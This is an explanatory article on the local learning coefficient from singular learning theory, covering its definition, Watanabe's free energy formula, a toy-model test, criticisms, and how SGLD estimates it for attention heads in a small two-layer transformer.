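# Measuring how the complexity of transformer components changes during training with local learning coefficients

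## Attention heads, training checkpoints and the loss

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the complexity of a trained neural network by how little its weights can change before its performance gets worse. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, including neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions. Since 2024, a small group of researchers has estimated the LLC for transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. They repeat the estimate at many points in training, and in later work they estimate it for one part of the network at a time to see which parts gain or lose complexity, when, and on what kind of text. Most of their findings come from one small language model with sixteen attention heads.

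### Training a network to predict the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a stretch of text (the context), the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary text needs no labelling for this task, because it already contains the next token. The loss for one prediction is its cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 nats if it was 0.01. A model that spread its probability evenly over 5,000 tokens would have a loss of 8.5 nats on every prediction.

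The loss is the average of these penalties over all positions in many sequences. For n sequences of K tokens each, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, use a formula that amounts to

$$\ell_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n(K-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log p_w\left(t^i_{k+1}\mid t^i_1,\ldots,t^i_k\right)$$

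where $t^i_k$ is the k-th token of the i-th sequence and $p_w$ is the probability that the model assigns when its weights are $w$. This is the empirical loss, an average over a sample of text. The population loss is the same average over the whole distribution from which the text comes. The distinction matters because the definition of the LLC refers to the population loss, which nobody can compute exactly, while every estimate of it has to work from a sample.

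The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, and $w$ stands for all of them together. They start at random values, and gradient descent then lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of sequences, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss on that batch, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss. $w$ is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss can be pictured as the height of the ground at that point. Training then moves $w$ downhill through this loss landscape, but unsteadily, because each batch gives a slightly different estimate of the slope.

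A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at one training step. With enough checkpoints, researchers can measure the network as it was at any point in a finished run.

### What an attention head reads and writes

A transformer first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in an embedding table. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its results. Because layers only add to the stream, an early layer's output remains available to later layers, mixed in with everything else. After the last layer, an unembedding table converts the total at each position into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

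Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position to another. At the position where the model is about to make a prediction, a head multiplies the residual vector by a query matrix to get a short vector called the query. It multiplies the residual vectors at that position and every earlier one by a key matrix to get a key for each. The dot product of the query with a key is a score for that position, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. These shares are the head's attention pattern, and a head "attends to" the positions with large shares. In a previous-token head, for example, nearly all of the share goes to the token just before the current one. The head then computes a value vector for each position with a third matrix, averages the values weighted by the shares, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual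 stream at the predicting position. The query and key matrices determine where a head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it writes.

Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot use one another's output. First-layer heads add their output to the stream before second-layer heads read it, so two heads in different layers can jointly do something that neither could do alone. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from 0, so head 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer.

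Full-size transformers alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. An attention-only transformer has no MLP layers.

### Regularities in text

A network lowers its loss by exploiting regularities in its training text. The studies of small language models distinguish several of them.

| Pattern | What it is | Example |
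|---|---|---|
| Bigram | Two tokens that often occur in a row | "Associated", then "Press" |
| n-gram | A common run of n adjacent tokens | "Chamber of", then "Commerce" |
| Skip n-gram | A common sequence with a gap of variable length | "prevent ...", then "from" |
| Multigram | Umbrella term for common sequences, with or without gaps | "more ... th", then "an" |
| Bracket-matching pattern | An opening mark that calls for a closing one | "( ... [ ... ]", then ")" |
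| Induction pattern | A sequence from earlier in the same context that starts again: [A][B] ... [A], then [B] | "Orla Quince ... Orla", then "Quince" |

The multigrams that matter in this work are mostly three or four tokens long. They can fall within a single word, because a small vocabulary can split a word into several tokens. Wang and colleagues, for example, count "Fitzgerald" among the trigrams (n-grams of length three) that one head learns. Their bracket category also includes quotation marks, "neither ... nor", and the question mark expected at the end of a sentence that opens with "Why". The papers use the term "Dyck pattern" for bracket matching, after Dyck languages, the name in formal language theory for sequences of correctly matched brackets. The difficult case is nesting, where the model has to close the inner bracket before the outer one.

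A model can use an n-gram or a skip n-gram only if training has stored that particular combination of tokens in the weights. The induction pattern is a general rule that works for any [A] and [B], including a name that never appeared in the training text. Bracket matching falls somewhere between the two, because there are few pairs to store but nested brackets require a procedure for choosing which one to close. A sensible measure of complexity should distinguish a long list of stored facts from a short rule, and much of the interest in measuring single heads comes from that expectation.

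Completing induction patterns is a simple form of in-context learning, the ability to use the context to make better predictions. Wang and colleagues measure this ability with a score from earlier work, the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. A more negative score means that the extra 450 tokens improve the model's predictions more.

The patterns also require different parts of the network. The embedding and unembedding tables are enough for bigrams, since the prediction depends only on the current token. A single attention head can handle a three-token skip n-gram. Wang and colleagues point out that longer multigrams may require heads in different layers to work together. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, do require this because they use information written by a head in an earlier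 layer. One-layer attention-only models do not form induction heads.

### The two-layer model

Most of the evidence comes from a model that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained for *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. It has two attention-only layers with 8 heads each, a residual stream of 256 numbers per position, and a context of 1,024 tokens. To keep the network small, they truncated GPT-2's 50,000-token vocabulary to 5,000 tokens. The network has 3,355,016 parameters. By their component count, the embedding and unembedding tables account for about three quarters of that total, and the sixteen heads together account for about 16 per cent. Each head has 32,768 weights in its four matrices, just under 1 per cent of the network. A learned positional embedding supplies information about word order directly to the calculation of queries and keys, without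 passing through the residual stream.

The training text was a filtered subset of the Pile, a large public collection of varied documents. Training ran for 50,000 steps with 100 sequences per batch, or about 5 billion tokens. Each of the 5 million sequences was used only once, so the model mostly memorised wording that recurs across documents. The learning rate, which sets the optimiser's step size, stayed constant at 0.001, so a bend in a training curve cannot come from a scheduled change in the learning rate. Hoogland and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, 5,000 in total, and did most of their analysis on every tenth one. They used plateaus in the LLC to divide the run into five stages, LM1 to LM5.

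They chose this architecture because it is among the smallest known to form induction heads, and because researchers at the AI company Anthropic had already worked out by hand how such models operate. The published account of what induction heads do and which other heads they rely on provides an independent check on a new measurement method. The model is also quick to train. One run took around 6 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, which makes it practical to repeat training from different random starting weights.

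The model is small and has no MLP layers, which full-size transformers have in every block, so results about its heads may not carry over to them. A larger vocabulary would make each bigram rarer, and Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the model's small one helped make the end of the bigram-learning stage so conspicuous.

### One number for the whole network

The loss is a single number for all 3.36 million parameters, so it doesn't show which heads changed or how. A drop of 0.1 nats over a thousand steps could mean that one head learned a widely useful rule, or that a dozen heads each stored a few more multigrams. The loss curve also doesn't show changes inside the network that leave its predictions as good as before.

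For more detail, researchers can compute the loss separately for certain positions or kinds of text, as the in-context learning score does, or ablate components. Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative (zeros, its average over a dataset, or its value on an unrelated input) while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The resulting rise in loss indicates how much the model's predictions depended on that component.

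Researchers can score a particular behaviour only if they know what to look for. Hoogland and colleagues' main practical argument for the LLC is that it can detect a change nobody anticipated, whereas designing a progress measure around one mechanism requires understanding that mechanism. They concede that the change still needs to be interpreted afterwards. The argument is weaker against ablation, because one can ablate every head at every checkpoint, and get a curve for each head, without any theory of what the heads do. The LLC of a head is therefore worth the extra computation only if it reveals something that the head's ablation curve does not.

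### Who does the research

Two connected groups produce most of this work. Timaeus, founded in October 2023, is a research organisation that uses singular learning theory to pursue AI safety. The other is the mathematician Daniel Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne. In *38.2*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Timaeus's executive director, Jesse Hoogland, said that Murfet first proposed the programme of applying the theory to AI alignment. According to Hoogland, Murfet and his students concentrate on the mathematics, while Timaeus trains the models, runs the measurements and tries to extend the techniques to larger systems.

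The main sources overlap considerably. The paper by Wang and colleagues has five authors, four of whom work at Timaeus; the fifth is Murfet. Three of the five also wrote the paper by Hoogland and colleagues, with co-authors from Oxford and Monash universities and an independent researcher. Murfet is one of the three inventors of the method for estimating the LLC, and Timaeus maintains the software that implements it. Both papers take their main results from the same training run, though each repeats part of the analysis on further runs. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected laboratories would be.

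The paper by Wang and colleagues passed peer review and was a spotlight presentation at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. However, reviewers do not normally retrain a model or rerun a sampler, and Timaeus has built its research programme on the usefulness of these measurements. An independent replication would take little time and effort by the standards of the field, since the settings and estimation code are public and the model trains in an afternoon.

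## What the local learning coefficient counts

The oldest measure of a statistical model's complexity is its number of parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models, adds a penalty of (d/2) log n for a model with d parameters and n data points, so each parameter adds the same amount. This count is a poor guide to the complexity of neural networks. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, cite work on pruning (deleting weights) and distillation (training a smaller network to imitate a larger one) as evidence that the amount of information in a trained network has little to do with its number of parameters. The count also can't show how complexity changes during training, because it is the same at the last step as at the first, when the weights are random.

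### Why neural networks are singular

Counting parameters works as a measure of complexity for regular models. A model is regular if no two parameter settings give the same predictions and every small change in the parameters changes the predictions at a nonzero rate. Formally, the second condition is that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the predictions respond to small parameter changes in each direction, is positive definite everywhere. A straight line fitted to noisy points is regular, since any change to the slope or intercept moves the line. A model that fails either condition is singular.

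An attention head meets neither condition. Its scores are dot products of queries with keys, so doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix does not change the attention pattern. More generally, one can apply any invertible linear map to the queries and undo it in the keys. Each query and key in the two-layer model has 32 numbers, so a head's weights can move in 32 × 32 = 1,024 independent directions without changing its output. The value and output matrices allow another 1,024.

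Those directions exist largely regardless of what the head has learned, so we can infer little about the head from them. Other free directions depend on the current values of the weights. For example, if a head's output matrix is zero, the head adds nothing to the residual stream, and the 24,576 weights in its other three matrices can take any values without changing the model's output. A useful measure of complexity has to reflect this second kind of degeneracy, which can appear and disappear during training.

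### Complexity as a rate of shrinkage

Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the population loss $\ell$, so that no weight setting in some small ball around $w^*$ has a lower loss. For a small tolerance $t$, let vol(t) be the volume of the weight settings $w$ in that ball with $\ell(w) - \ell(w^*) < t$. In the form that Wang and colleagues use, the local learning coefficient is

$$\lambda(w^*) = -\lim_{t\to 0^+}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}(t/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(t)}$$

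The fraction inside the logarithm is the share of the low-loss region that remains when the tolerance halves. If half of the region remains, the LLC is 1, and if a quarter remains, it is 2. An LLC of 100 means one part in 2¹⁰⁰ remains.

This means the LLC can be expressed in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, which can cut a region in half, so picking out one part in 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits. The LLC is therefore the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the permitted excess loss halves. In a regular model, the loss near a minimum is a quadratic bowl. Halving the permitted loss narrows the bowl by a factor of √2 in every direction, so each parameter takes another half bit to specify. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) gives the general rule that the LLC is d/2 when the loss constrains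 all d parameters, and each free direction lowers it. The two-layer language model has 3.36 million parameters, so its LLC is at most about 1.68 million bits per halving.

Four small loss functions illustrate the calculation. Each has its minimum at zero, and every weight ranges from −1 to 1.

| Loss | Region with loss below t | vol(t) | LLC | Half the rank of the Hessian at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
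| w₁² + w₂² | Disc of radius √t | πt | 1 | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ free | Strip of width 2√t | 4√t | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w⁴, one weight | Interval of length 2t^(1/4) | 2t^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 |
| w₁²w₂² | A cross around both axes | 4√t (1 + ½ log(1/t)) | 1/2 | 0 |

The first loss is the regular case, where each of the two weights contributes half a bit. In the second, one weight has no effect on the loss, so it contributes no bits. In both cases, counting the directions that affect the loss is enough to find the coefficient.

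In the third example, where the loss is w⁴, the LLC differs from a count of curved directions. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures curvature. At w = 0 the second derivative of w⁴ is zero, just as it would be if the loss did not depend on w, so a count of curved directions leaves w out. But w still has to stay within 0.1 of zero to keep the loss below 0.0001. For a loss of w², it would have to stay within 0.01. The LLC for w⁴ is 1/4, halfway between the values for a fully determined weight (1/2) and an irrelevant one (0).

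The fourth loss looks contrived but comes from a very simple singular model. Suppose that a model predicts y = w₁w₂x, and that in truth y does not depend on x. The mean squared error is then proportional to w₁²w₂², which is zero if either weight is zero. The low-loss region is a cross whose four arms are widest where they meet. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, works through the same example to show that the area shrinks a little more slowly than √t because of the extra logarithm. Watanabe's general law for the volume allows for such terms:

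$$\mathrm{vol}(t) \approx c\,t^{\lambda}\,(-\log t)^{m-1}$$

The whole number m is the multiplicity, which is 2 at the centre of the cross and 1 in the other three examples. The logarithm slows convergence but doesn't change the limit. At t = 0.01, the formula in the table gives −log₂(vol(t/2)/vol(t)) as 0.36, and at t = 0.000001 it still gives only 0.44, while the limit is 0.5.

Ordinary steepness affects only the constant c. A loss of 1,000w² has a much narrower valley than w², but halving the tolerance shrinks both valleys by the same factor, so both have an LLC of 1/2. The LLC therefore does not measure how flat or wide a valley is. Lau and colleagues also prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, whereas curvature can change.

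The LLC is a property of a point in a loss landscape that depends on the data, so the same weights can have one LLC on English prose and another on code. The ball around that point has to be small because, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes, the most degenerate point inside the ball determines the exponent for the whole ball. The definition also assumes a local minimum, which a checkpoint from the middle of training almost certainly isn't. Exact values are rare, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) still derives upper bounds for networks far simpler than a transformer. Every LLC reported for a language model is an estimate from a sampler, which has its own sources of error.

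### Trading loss against complexity

The exponent matters to Watanabe's theory because it determines how a Bayesian learner divides its confidence between regions of weight space. Bayesian learning starts from a prior, a probability distribution φ over weight settings. It multiplies the prior probability of each setting by the probability that the setting gives to the data, and the rescaled result is the posterior. With n samples and an average loss of $L_n(w)$, the second factor is $\exp(-nL_n(w))$. The free energy of a region $\mathcal{W}$ is minus the logarithm of its total:

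$$F_n(\mathcal{W}) = -\log\int_{\mathcal{W}} e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

A region with a lower free energy has a higher posterior probability, and a difference of 7 in free energy corresponds to odds of about 1,100 to 1. Watanabe's free energy formula approximates this integral when n is large:

$$F_n(\mathcal{W}) \approx nL + \lambda\log n$$

Here L is the loss at the best point of the region and λ is its LLC. The formula omits a log log n term, which appears when the multiplicity exceeds 1, and a term that stays bounded as n grows, which includes the effect of the prior.

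A rough argument shows where λ log n comes from. With n samples, a weight setting whose excess loss is below about 1/n keeps most of its posterior weight, while one whose excess loss is 10/n keeps less than one part in 20,000. The integral is therefore roughly $e^{-nL}$ times the volume of settings with an excess loss below 1/n. By the volume law, that volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, so the negative logarithm of the product is nL + λ log n.

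Suppose that region A has a loss of 1.00 and an LLC of 10, and that region B has a loss of 0.99 and an LLC of 30. At 10,000 samples, the free energies are about 10,092 for A and 10,176 for B, so nearly all of the posterior probability is in A, despite its higher loss. At 30,000 samples, the free energies are about 30,103 for A and 30,009 for B, so nearly all of the probability is in B. The free energies are equal when 0.01n = 20 log n, at about 19,800 samples.

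The switch is abrupt. If we ignore the bounded terms, the odds are about 1,100 to 1 in favour of A at 19,000 samples and about 1,500 to 1 in favour of B at 20,600. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only as log n, so a switch can only be towards lower loss and higher LLC. A region with both a lower loss and a lower LLC than A would have been more probable all along, so there would be no switch.

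When there are many regions, a growing dataset should move the posterior through a series of such jumps, from simple and inaccurate solutions to complex and accurate ones. This sequence is also called the singular learning process. It resembles network training, where the loss often plateaus and then drops. This resemblance is the reason to expect the LLC to rise in steps over a training run. The explanation is incomplete, because the estimated LLC of the two-layer language model also falls for part of its training, which the simple formula does not account for.

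### The test on a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of learning in a network small enough for exact calculation. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic had introduced the toy model a year earlier to study how a network stores more features than it has dimensions. This version takes six numbers, only one of which is nonzero, compresses them to two, and is trained to reconstruct the original six. It has 18 parameters: six biases and 12 weights, which can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, one per input.

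The critical points of the loss (points where the slope is zero) include regular polygons. In the hexagon, all six arrows have the same length and point to the corners of a regular hexagon. In the pentagon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the network doesn't use the sixth input. The LLC of each is half the number of parameter directions that the loss determines. Rotating all six arrows together never changes the loss, so the hexagon has 17 determined directions out of 18 and an LLC of 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary within limits, which frees three more directions and lowers the LLC to 7. The hexagon has the lower loss, 0.0482 against 0.0687.

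According to the free energy formula, the posterior should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at 601 samples. Chen and colleagues checked this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves through weight space at random and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They drew ten datasets at each sample size and sorted the sampled weights by the number of corners. The posterior switched between 600 and 700 samples.

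The match is good, but it depends on the bounded terms, which are not negligible at such small n. With the loss and LLC terms alone, the predicted switch would come at about 445 samples. It reaches 601 only after a correction for the prior, which Chen and colleagues assume to be the main part of the bounded terms. They say that these terms are not well understood. They also warn against reading much into any agreement below 400 samples, where their sorting of the samples becomes unreliable.

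To compare with ordinary training, they ran stochastic gradient descent (SGD), gradient descent on small random batches, on 1,000 samples. They started one set of runs close to a four-cornered solution with a high loss, because that made transitions easier to observe. They started a second set of 400 runs from random draws from the posterior for 100 samples. The runs spent long periods on plateaus, and the loss on each plateau matched that of a critical point they had already classified. When a run moved between plateaus, the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". Such moves were uncommon, occurring in seven of 30 runs with different random seeds.

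Events in the SGD runs happened in the order the Bayesian picture predicts, but the runs did not end where it predicts. The pentagon-to-hexagon switch, the only transition that the paper predicted and then confirmed in the posterior, never appeared in SGD. For n = 1,000, the paper's formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon over the pentagon, yet runs trained on 1,000 samples reached the pentagon and stayed there, or moved on to a variant with the same LLC as the hexagon and a higher loss. This is probably because the posterior can shift its probability between two regions however far apart they are, whereas SGD has to travel from one to the other and may meet a barrier.

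Chen and colleagues responded with a weaker claim, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that every transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same two regions at some sample size, but a Bayesian transition need not have a counterpart in training. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two. The hypothesis is not very restrictive, however. If one ignores the bounded terms, a Bayesian transition exists whenever the loss falls and the LLC rises, so the hypothesis amounts to the claim that every drop in loss comes with a rise in complexity. It does not predict when a transition happens or which of several possible ones occurs. Most of the observed transitions also start from four-cornered solutions, where the loss function is not as smooth as the theory requires and where Chen and colleagues had only estimates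 of the LLC, some of them negative at the standard settings.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

The toy model illustrates a general objection, which is that Watanabe's theorems don't connect the free energy formula to the course of training. The formula describes an equilibrium distribution over weights for each dataset size, while training follows a single path through weight space as the number of steps grows.

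According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), SGD formally samples from a tempered posterior if its steps are small, its batches are much smaller than the dataset, and the pattern of its gradient noise changes only slowly across parameter space. In a tempered posterior, the data count for less than they normally would. The temperature is the degree of this discount, and it rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. A hotter posterior behaves like one based on fewer samples, so it should favour a lower LLC. Consistent with this, Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches both led to lower estimated LLCs, and to better accuracy on unseen images, when they trained the image classifier ResNet18.

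Real training breaks these assumptions. The proofs use Langevin dynamics, which adds independent random noise of equal strength in every direction to each gradient step. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) points out that the noise from random batches has more structure than this. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) identifies a problem with the order of limits. A posterior with almost no noise describes a process that has had unlimited time to cross barriers, while gradient descent with no noise stops at the first minimum it reaches, so the two can reach different solutions. The missing hexagon transition is consistent with this difference.

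Larsson (2026) makes the most direct theoretical progress in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, which studies how Langevin dynamics move among weight settings with the minimum loss. For the loss w₁²w₂², his calculation suggests that a process starting on one arm of the cross drifts along it until it hits the centre, and stays there. In general, the dynamics move towards points with a lower LLC, or with a higher multiplicity at the same LLC, and the pull becomes stronger as they get closer. So a preference for degenerate solutions need not depend on Bayesian inference. But the result assumes uniform noise and a loss that is analytic (equal to its own power series around every point), and Larsson does not prove that the real process converges to the limit he describes. Because the result concerns drift at constant loss, it also cannot explain the staircases,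 which consist of jumps to solutions with a lower loss and a higher LLC.

The question is therefore open. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) treats the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to the stages of SGD training. Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

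The measurements themselves depend less on the answer. The LLC is defined for a loss function and a point, regardless of how the weights reached that point. Researchers can measure how fast the low-loss volume shrinks around any network's weights, whether those came from SGD, a sampler or someone setting them by hand. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes this approach, in which researchers treat the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a Bayesian model in its own right. The missing link is needed to claim that a head's LLC rose because of a trade-off between loss and complexity, or that the formula could have predicted the step at which it rose.

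### Infinite data and simple functions

In the Alignment Forum post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) rejects the objection about gradient descent because he considers SGD close enough to Bayesian sampling in practice. He instead criticizes the theory's reliance on infinite data, its assumption of analytic losses, and the idea that a low LLC means a simple function. Murfet replied at length in the comments. Although Murfet works on the theory, he thinks the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning is wider than Skalse does.

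Skalse objects that the infinite-data limit leaves nothing to explain, because classical learning theory already shows that well-behaved learners generalise once they have enough data. Murfet replies that the range in which an asymptotic formula works must be determined empirically. He cites the toy model, where the formula worked well at several hundred samples, and accepts that nobody knows whether it holds for language models with the amounts of data they are actually trained on.

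A sharper version of this objection appears in the essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, which argues that the error at finite n can be enormous in networks with many parameters, and that the theory requires exact degeneracies. A one-weight example shows why exactness matters. The loss w⁴ + 0.0001w² has an LLC of 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero, but only where the excess loss is below about 0.00000002. At larger tolerances the loss behaves like w⁴, with an exponent near 1/4, and a posterior would need tens of millions of samples to reveal the difference. Trained networks probably have few exactly flat directions. A sampler working at a finite scale would return something near 1/4 here, which is arguably the more informative number, but it is not the LLC as defined. The objection therefore holds against treating an estimated LLC as the theoretical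 one, but has less force against using estimates to compare networks at the same scale. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) goes further and measures the volume itself at a chosen finite tolerance.

The requirement that losses be analytic matters most for networks with ReLU units, such as the toy model, because a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a kink. The two-layer language model is an attention-only transformer without ReLU units, and its matrix products and softmax functions are analytic, so this objection largely doesn't apply to it.

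Skalse's main argument is that the LLC may not measure complexity in the ordinary sense. He describes a 15-parameter model for polynomials up to the fourth degree, in which each power's coefficient is a product of weights and higher powers have more factors. More weight settings produce x⁴ than produce the simpler curves that pass through the same data point. By his account, x⁴ therefore has the lowest LLC and a Bayesian learner would favour it, although most people would call it the more complicated guess. The general theory doesn't settle whether a low LLC goes with a simple function, because that depends on how a model's weights map to functions.

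Murfet accepted the point and wrote that the LLC measures how much information it takes to refine a nearly correct weight setting within a particular model, not how short a description of the function could be. He also agreed that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well, and said its value for now is in studying phase transitions and emerging structure. Skalse also expects the theory to be useful for this, and believes that a low LLC probably does go with simplicity in neural networks.

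Another commenter supported this by arguing that simpler data leave more directions free. If a network with three hidden neurons could have generated the data, a network with four has one more than it needs. It can switch that neuron off and let its remaining weights vary, or divide one neuron's work between two in any proportion. But the argument assumes that the simplicity of data should be measured by the size of the network needed to produce them, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Similarly, it is plausible that an attention head that follows a short rule such as induction should have a lower LLC than one that memorises a long list of multigrams, but this doesn't follow from the theorems. Researchers can test it only by finding out separately what each head does.

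## Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

Nobody can directly measure the volume of a low-loss region in a space with 3.36 million dimensions, so the standard method estimates the LLC from an average loss instead. A sampler starts at a checkpoint and repeatedly makes random changes to the weights, with a bias towards low loss and towards the starting weights. The further the average loss rises above the checkpoint's loss, the higher the estimated LLC.

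### Why an average loss gives an exponent

Lau and colleagues define the estimate at a checkpoint $w^*$ as

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left[\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right]$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on n samples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over weights drawn from the local posterior:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

The term with $L_n$ makes high-loss weights unlikely, and its strength depends on the inverse temperature β. Ordinary Bayesian learning uses β = 1, and smaller values reduce the influence of the data. The other term penalises the squared distance from the checkpoint, replacing the small ball in the definition of the LLC. The localisation strength γ controls how close this term keeps the weights to the checkpoint.

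The formula follows from the volume law. If we ignore the distance penalty and assume that the volume of weights with an excess loss below t is proportional to $t^\lambda$, the amount of weight space at an excess loss of about t is proportional to $t^{\lambda-1}$. The local posterior multiplies this by $e^{-n\beta t}$. The excess loss therefore follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying its average by nβ gives λ.

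If the power law were exact, any value of nβ would give the same estimate. In a real network, the exponent can vary with the tolerance, so nβ determines which scale the estimate describes. The recommended choice from Watanabe's theory is β = 1/log n. At this β, the average of $nL_n$ matches the two main terms of the free energy, nL + λ log n. Subtracting $nL_n(w^*)$ and dividing by log n then gives λ.

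Hitchcock and Hoogland explain in *From Global to Local* (2025) that the estimate has no systematic error in the limit of infinite data if the posterior covers only a bounded region around a minimum. The distance penalty discourages large moves but sets no boundary, so it does not meet this condition. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the formula still gives the LLC for suitable values of γ, but leave the exact conditions to future work.

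### Running the sampler

Drawing weights from the local posterior exactly would require the gradient on the whole dataset at every step. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, uses a small batch instead. Its update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big] + \eta_t$$

where $L_m$ is the loss on a batch of m samples, ε is the step size, and $\eta_t$ is fresh random noise with variance ε for each weight. The gradient term moves the weights downhill, the γ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise pushes them away again. The weights therefore never settle at one point. If the steps are small enough, they visit each region roughly in proportion to its probability under the local posterior.

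The full procedure for one training run is as follows.

1. Load a checkpoint $w^*$ and calculate its loss on a sample of text.
2. Start a chain (one sequence of updates) at $w = w^*$.
3. Take a batch of text, calculate the loss and its gradient at the current weights, and record the loss.
4. Apply the SGLD update.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the chain is long enough. Discard the first part, the burn-in, if the chain needs time to settle.
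6. Average the recorded losses, subtract the checkpoint's loss, and multiply by nβ.
7. Run more chains from the same checkpoint with different noise, average their estimates, and compare them.
8. Move to the next checkpoint and repeat everything with the same settings.

To measure a single head, researchers apply the update only to that head's weights. Wang and colleagues used these settings for the two-layer language model:

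| Setting | What it controls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | Length of each move and amount of noise | 0.001 |
| nβ | Influence of the loss | 30 |
| Localisation strength γ | Pull towards the checkpoint | 200 |
| Chains | Number of independent repeats | 4 |
| Draws per chain | Number of recorded losses | 200 |
| Burn-in | Draws to discard at the start | 0 |

The chains are short, at 200 draws, and no draws are discarded, although every chain starts at the checkpoint, where the excess loss is zero. The strong pull towards the checkpoint limits the resulting bias. In a nearly flat direction, each update removes εγ/2, or 10 per cent, of the displacement, so the starting point has little effect after a few dozen steps. The missing burn-in lowers the estimate by less than 3 per cent in such a direction. Once the chain has settled, a weight that hardly affects the loss is typically about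 0.07 from its value in the checkpoint.

Each checkpoint requires 800 gradient calculations. For 500 checkpoints, the total is 400,000, eight times the number of steps in the training run. Every additional head or dataset requires its own chains. Researchers therefore keep the chains short and measure only some of the checkpoints.

### A quadratic valley

A simple case shows how much the settings affect the result. Suppose that the loss rises by hv²/2 when the weights move a distance v in some direction, so h is the curvature in that direction. The local posterior for v is then a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average excess loss is h/2 times this variance, and multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

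$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

In such a valley, every direction with positive curvature adds 1/2 to the theoretical LLC, however slight the curvature. A direction with curvature h adds close to 1/2 to the estimate only when nβh is much larger than γ. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, nβh equals γ at a curvature of 6.7, where the direction adds 0.25.

The formula also assumes perfect sampling, but SGLD moves in finite steps, which overshoot in steep directions. Solving the update exactly for a quadratic loss, ignoring batch noise, shows that finite steps multiply the contribution by 1/(1 − ε(nβh + γ)/4).

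| Curvature h | Theoretical LLC | Estimate with perfect sampling | Estimate with step size 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 2.34 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Directions with low curvature therefore contribute too little to the estimate, and those with very high curvature contribute too much. When the curvature h is well below 6.7, a direction contributes about 0.075h, so doubling the curvature doubles the contribution, whereas the theoretical LLC would not change.

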